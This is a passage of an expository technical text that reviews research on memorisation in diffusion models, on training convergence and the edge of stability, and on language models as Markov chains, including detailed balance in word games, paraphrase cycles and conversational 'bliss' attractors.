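Two ways to avoid copies are to use more data and to stop training early. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 faces and measured their quality and the share that were copies. They counted a face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

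Image quality peaked after about 100,000 weight updates, whatever the size of the training set. The model began to copy training images after about 300 updates per image in the set. With 1,024 images, it therefore produced good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 updates. With ten times as many images, that period would end at about 3 million updates by the same rule. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the quality was good.

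Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed memorisation in proportion to their size even when every update used every image. Models at the same stage of training had then seen each of their images equally often, so less frequent exposure to each image does not explain the delay.

Their explanation is that networks tend to learn smooth functions first. One part of the optimal correction varies smoothly and is almost the same for any large sample of faces. The other part changes sharply around each training image, so the network learns it later. They analysed a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, trained on Gaussian data. Its training is linear, so the error in each direction decays as e^(−λτ), where τ is the training time and λ is a rate that depends on the direction. Learning in the fast directions brings the network close to the true distribution,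 at rates that don't depend on the number of examples. Learning in the slow directions fits individual examples, at rates that fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

The useful model is therefore one whose training stops before it reaches the optimum. It resembles the restricted Boltzmann machines that generated good digits only when sampling stopped before equilibrium.

The face experiments trained networks with 1 to 16 million weights, using gradient descent with momentum instead of the more common Adam method. On artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer updates. Wider networks reached both stages sooner. If the training set is large enough for a given network, the network cannot memorise it however long training lasts.

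Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider it largely settled that large diffusion models mostly don't memorise because training ends long before memorisation would begin. It is less clear what a model learns before that point. When they trained models on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour photographs, quality improved, got worse, and improved again, although they had expected it to improve steadily until copying started. They could not explain this, and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They also found that the usual quality measures were almost the same whether they compared generated images with training images or with unseen ones, even when the model was producing copies, so a developer can't use these measures to decide when to stop training.

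Stopping training when the loss on unseen images is lowest, before overfitting makes it rise, may still be too late to keep a diffusion model from reproducing features of its training images. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and had them generate images from identical noise. Early in training, different models produced nearly the same faces, an agreement that *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also reports before memorisation. The faces then became less alike, and some took on features of their own model's training images while the loss on unseen images was still falling. Fewer than one in a thousand counted as copies by the usual test. This kind of bias could matter for private data such as medical images, even if the model never reproduces a complete image.

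### What is known about the training loss

Proofs that training converges exist mainly for very wide networks. In 2019 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough, but the required width grows as a high power of the number of examples. In such a network, each weight has to move so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, and the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Practical networks are usually much narrower than these proofs require. The proofs also do not establish what a network does beyond fitting its training examples. The three rules at the start of this section all had zero training error, but only one worked as a memory. A diffusion model's loss cannot reach zero because the noise is random, but a model that converged to the lowest possible training loss would generate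 copies of its training examples.

Unlike a Hopfield energy, the training loss can also rise after an update. For a one-dimensional loss of ½λx², gradient descent with step size η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. The loss falls if the curvature λ is below 2/η, and above that value each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training with the full dataset often increases the largest curvature to about 2/η and then keeps it near there. At this "edge of stability", the loss rises and falls from step to step but still decreases over longer periods, so proofs that assume a decrease at every step don't apply.

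This limit may help prevent memorisation. Marion and Wu describe earlier work showing that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature is too high for its step size. The minimum that corresponds to copying is usually very sharp, so large steps can keep training from settling there. They point out that this argument concerns where training can end, not what happens along the way. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) argues that training should not be expected to converge at all when the step size is constant and there are several equilibria. In its simplified model, the weights stay near one equilibrium for a long time and occasionally move quickly to another, so memorisation can come and go during a single training run.

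## A language model's text as a Markov chain

The convergence proof for the Boltzmann machine extends to other finite Markov chains, and we can describe a language model that writes one token at a time as such a chain. The resulting theorem is correct, but it applies to texts far longer than any computer will ever write. Measurements of generated text of ordinary length are more informative, although researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from some of them than the evidence supports.

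### The context window as a state

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as all the text in the model's context window. Each step draws one token and adds it to the end, dropping the oldest token if the window is already full. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current window, so the windows form a Markov chain. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of at most K tokens, the chain has roughly V^K states.

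The tokens by themselves don't form a Markov chain, because each one depends on many earlier tokens. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) therefore treats such text as non-Markovian. The two descriptions are compatible because they define the state differently.

The proof that the chain converges has four steps.

1. At any temperature above zero, the softmax at the end of the model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability.
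2. K new tokens replace the whole contents of the window. From any text, the model can therefore reach any full window in exactly K steps.
3. Texts shorter than K tokens only get longer, so the chain leaves them for good. The full windows form a single group without a fixed period, and the chain has exactly one stationary distribution.
4. To find the speed, pick a target window and compare the starting windows that make it most and least likely after n tokens. Let ε be the smallest probability of moving between any two full windows in K steps. If the model first writes K extra tokens, every start has a chance of at least ε of reaching each of those two windows. The highest probability therefore falls, and the lowest rises, by at least ε times the gap between them. The gap shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 2ε.

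After n tokens, where n is at least K, the probability of any particular window is therefore within

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

of its stationary value. The brackets mean rounding down, and the −1 allows for the tokens that a short prompt needs to fill the window.

### How little the bound guarantees

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 50,000^1,000 full windows, or about 10^4699. The probabilities of reaching them from a given start add up to 1, so the smallest, ε, is at most about 10^−4699. The bound starts at 1 and would take at least 3 × 10^4701 tokens to fall to one half. Even then it would be useless, because it would only limit the error in each window's probability to one half, and the average window has a probability of about 10^−4699.

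Zekri and colleagues set ε to 10^−6 in a plot of the bound that included larger models. The value cannot be that large for any model whose window can hold more than a million different texts.

Real models may still converge quickly even though the bound is weak. Suppose a model ignored its input and drew every token uniformly at random. Its ε would be V^−K, the largest possible value, yet it would reach its stationary distribution after K tokens. The proof for the Boltzmann machine would give the correct convergence time for this model, because δ in that proof measures how much the outcomes from different starts have in common, and here they are identical. But finding δ for a real language model would mean comparing an astronomical number of starts.

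Zekri and colleagues observed convergence directly in a small transformer trained on a string of 40 binary digits, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. With two tokens and a window of three, the chain had only 14 states. It took about 30 steps to converge at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps. Low temperatures slow a Boltzmann machine's convergence in the same way.

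### Ordinary use breaks the assumptions

The theorem needs a positive probability for every token, a process that never stops, and a window that changes only when the model adds a token and the oldest one drops out. Common ways of using language models violate these conditions:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the text must end in a fixed point or a cycle, and the prompt can determine which. A model that had learned the digit rule exactly would have four possible endings: all zeros, all ones, alternating digits, or 0011 repeated.
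- Truncated sampling gives zero probability to unlikely tokens. The chain is still finite and has at least one stationary distribution, but it may have several, in separate groups of windows that cannot reach each other.
- An end-of-text token normally stops the model. If we treat a finished text as a state that never changes, every finished text has its own stationary distribution, and the prompt affects which one the model reaches. Sagawa avoided this in experiments by letting the model write on past the token.
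- Users and tools add text from outside. The result of a web search, for example, depends on the state of the web, which the window does not contain.
- Many agents, meaning programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, summarise old text instead of dropping it token by token. Others keep a set of instructions permanently at the front, which makes every window without those instructions impossible.

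Some of these systems may still converge. To prove it, one would have to include the tools, users and editing rules in the state, then check that every state can be reached from every other.

### A limit without the prompt

Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit is of little use because it is the same for every prompt. A question about tax law and a request for a poem lead to the same distribution over windows. Zekri and colleagues suggest that a model's stationary distribution can serve as "a proxy of its understanding of natural language". But a user wants text that depends on the prompt, and that dependence disappears as the chain converges, just as a Hopfield network with random updates loses its memory.

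Most conversations end before they reach the states that the limit describes. The stationary distribution gives probability zero to every text shorter than the window. If a window holds 100,000 tokens and a conversation ends after 5,000, every state in the conversation is one that the chain eventually leaves for good.

### Detailed balance in a word game

The chain of windows cannot satisfy detailed balance. A window holding "the cat sat" can become "cat sat on", but it cannot go back in one step, because new tokens enter only at the end. Detailed balance is possible only if the states are larger units that a model replaces as a whole.

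Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested this with a word game. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), such as ATTITUDE, and asked for another, then used each answer as the next prompt. Each state was a single word, so the chain was small enough to measure. They collected 20,000 answers from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, and GPT-5 nano 645. All but 15 of GPT-5 nano's words could reach one another through the observed transitions.

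If detailed balance holds, each word f has a potential E(f), which plays the part of an energy, and

ln [P(f→g)/P(g→f)] = β[E(f) − E(g)].

The differences on the right-hand side sum to zero around any closed loop of words. So for three words, the product of the three transition probabilities must be the same in both directions around the triangle. Song and colleagues could measure both products for 140 triangles in GPT-5 nano's data, and the two agreed within the measurement error.

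They also studied a more complicated agent that used several models and prompts to propose formulas for a dataset. They estimated a potential for each formula from 50,228 recorded transitions. The two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.92. They conclude that language models may work by implicitly learning such potentials rather than sets of rules and strategies. A potential measures how far a state seems to be from the goal.

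### Transitions seen in only one direction

The equation contains a ratio, so it can be tested directly only on pairs of states with transitions in both directions. For the formula agent, the correlation of 0.92 comes from 1,317 such pairs, while another 18,935 pairs had transitions in only one direction. In the word game, 329 pairs had transitions in both directions and 8,805 in only one. A process that strongly violates detailed balance would produce one-way pairs like these. For example, all the pairs in the earlier one-way ring of three states are one-way, so the ring would contribute nothing to the correlation.

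Most of the one-way pairs may reflect a lack of data, since many of these transitions occurred only once. Song and colleagues checked whether the missing reverse transitions were rare enough to be consistent with the fitted potentials, and for most pairs they were. But a rare reverse transition and one that never happens look the same in a sample of this size, so the check only weakly supports detailed balance.

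The correlation also needs a baseline, because the potentials were fitted to the same transitions they were used to explain. Song and colleagues provide one baseline by sending each state's transitions to random targets, and another by generating new data from the fitted potentials. They also ran models on a meaningless game, in which the model predicted the next number in a random list and its answer became the seed for another list.

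| Task | Two-way pairs | Correlation | With random targets | With data generated from the potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Letters that sum to 100, GPT-5 nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Digits that sum to 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
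| Letter sums divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random numbers, GPT-5 nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random numbers, Qwen2.5 models | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The formula agent's result is far above its baseline. The other results are less clear because two tasks have very few pairs and the result for words starting with S is not far above that for the random numbers. When Song and colleagues kept only the formula agent's 615 best-sampled pairs, its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The evidence therefore supports a tendency towards detailed balance among two-way pairs, with measurable departures from it.

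Claude's data could hardly have failed the test. In its game, PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE each had transitions in both directions with ATTITUDE and with no other word. These four words therefore form no closed loop, so suitable potentials exist for them whatever the transition probabilities are. The model never returned to two other words, TURKEY and BUZZY, after leaving them. It went from TURKEY to ATTITUDE 3,521 times without ever going from ATTITUDE to TURKEY.

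Detailed balance would also have a simpler explanation than the model estimating its distance from a goal. Suppose a model ignored the word in its prompt and chose each answer with a fixed probability for each word. At equilibrium, the frequency of going from one word to another would be the product of their probabilities, and the reverse transition would be equally frequent. Detailed balance would hold exactly, and the potential would reflect only how often the model produces each word.

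Song and colleagues also measured the direction of transitions between formulas using a different potential, a function with 49 parameters that estimates a formula's potential from its form. Of 9,769 frequent transitions, 69.56% lowered this potential, 25.83% raised it and the rest left it unchanged. An automated search had chosen the function by how well it made transitions go downhill, so the majority of falls is partly a result of the method. Under detailed balance, rises and falls are equally common at equilibrium, because every transition happens as often as its reverse. But the 69.56% counts each kind of transition once, regardless of how often it would occur at equilibrium, so it doesn't test detailed balance.

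### Text read backwards

Sagawa measured how far continuous text is from being reversible by taking the log probability a model assigns to a text and subtracting the log probability it assigns to the reversed text. The average of this difference over text the model writes is never negative, and it is zero only if every text is as probable as its reverse.

The main test used about 500 samples of 120 tokens from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Reversing the tokens gave a large value, mostly because the result was ungrammatical. A sequence such as "book a is This" is improbable whatever the text is about. Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of the sentences while keeping each one intact. The value was much smaller but still positive, and it fell further when groups of two or three sentences stayed together.

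To test whether the remaining irreversibility was related to meaning, Sagawa had five newer language models write four-sentence texts. Each model wrote 100 chains of events, such as a glass that slips from a hand, falls and breaks, and 100 lists of unrelated facts. When GPT-2 computed the probabilities, reversing the order of the sentences reduced the probability of the event chains significantly more than that of the lists in three of the five collections. The other two showed small differences in the same direction. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a model about 30 times larger, the difference was significant in all five, though only barely in one. Reversing the order of the tokens instead produced differences with no consistent direction.

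Sagawa does not claim that this measures causality. The effect could also come from the order of events in time or from storytelling conventions. A positive value for sentence reversal also does not strictly rule out detailed balance between sentences, because every sample started from the same end-of-text marker and not from equilibrium.

These results don't contradict those of Song and colleagues. In the word game, each call replaced one complete answer with another, and the sequence of answers didn't form a narrative, whereas each sentence in continuous text builds on the ones before it. Whether generated text looks reversible therefore depends on what counts as a state.

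### Paraphrases that alternate

Feeding a model's output back to it can also produce attractors. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous paraphrase. A sentence has a vast number of possible paraphrases, but the models soon began to alternate between two versions. In one run, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7 and "acts as a protection" in round 8. In round 9 it repeated its round 7 wording almost unchanged.

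Wang and colleagues scored runs by how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, where 1 means identical. The English averages they list range from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, so most of these cycles were approximate. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, but there is separate evidence that the texts alternated: versions from even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd-numbered rounds, while the two groups differed.

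The task helps explain the period of two. The instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from repeating its input, and the previous version is a good paraphrase of the current one. By the later rounds, each version had become about as easy to predict from the next as the next was from it. Other reversible tasks gave similar results. The score was 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.86 for repeated polishing, but only 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style.

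The alternation was observed in experiments and does not follow from the theorem about windows. In each round, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which made the process nearly deterministic. Determinism alone would guarantee some cycle, but that cycle could have been enormously long. Instead, it was usually about two steps long and appeared within 15 rounds. It persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more.

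If sampling were truly random and every text had a positive probability, such a cycle could not be permanent, but it could still last a very long time, like an agreeing state of the two-unit Boltzmann machine.

### Conversations that drift towards bliss

In May 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document about the models' behaviour and safety. When two copies of Claude talked freely to each other, they tended to move from philosophical questions about consciousness to profuse gratitude, and then to spiritual themes, emoji and meditative "silence". *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, quotes a line from these conversations: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". According to the system card passages in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*,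 nobody intentionally trained the model to do this. Some conversations ended naturally at the gratitude stage.

In this attractor, unlike the earlier ones, only summary features of the conversation settle, such as its themes and tone. The full state never settles because the transcript grows with every message, so the model never receives the same input twice. The growing transcript may also help keep the themes and tone stable, since each grateful message gives the next speaker more gratitude to respond to.

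It cannot be the limit in the theorem either, because such a conversation can settle while its opening messages are still in the window. The theorem describes what happens after those messages have left the window.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found similar behaviour in models from other companies when copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the bliss stages in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. The conversations still ended in clusters specific to each model, which agrees with earlier work by Ko and Geiping on the models' internal representations. Where a conversation ended also affected the models' responses to later test questions, which were safest after conversations that had reached bliss.

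*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) makes a related claim about single models. When prompted to keep attending to its own processing, a model tended to report subjective experience. The paper calls this an attractor, partly because models from different companies described the state in more similar terms than they described control states. But similar answers to similar prompts could also come from similar training data. Showing that there is an attractor would require starting from very different texts to see whether they lead to the same state, or disturbing a model that has settled to see whether it returns.

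Song and colleagues ran the first kind of test on their word game. They started 100 runs per model from different words and strings, including meaningless ones such as ZZXX, and each run lasted ten steps. ATTITUDE came up in 89 of Claude's runs and 99 of Gemini's, usually within two steps. Claude then mostly failed to find another valid word, while Gemini alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE.
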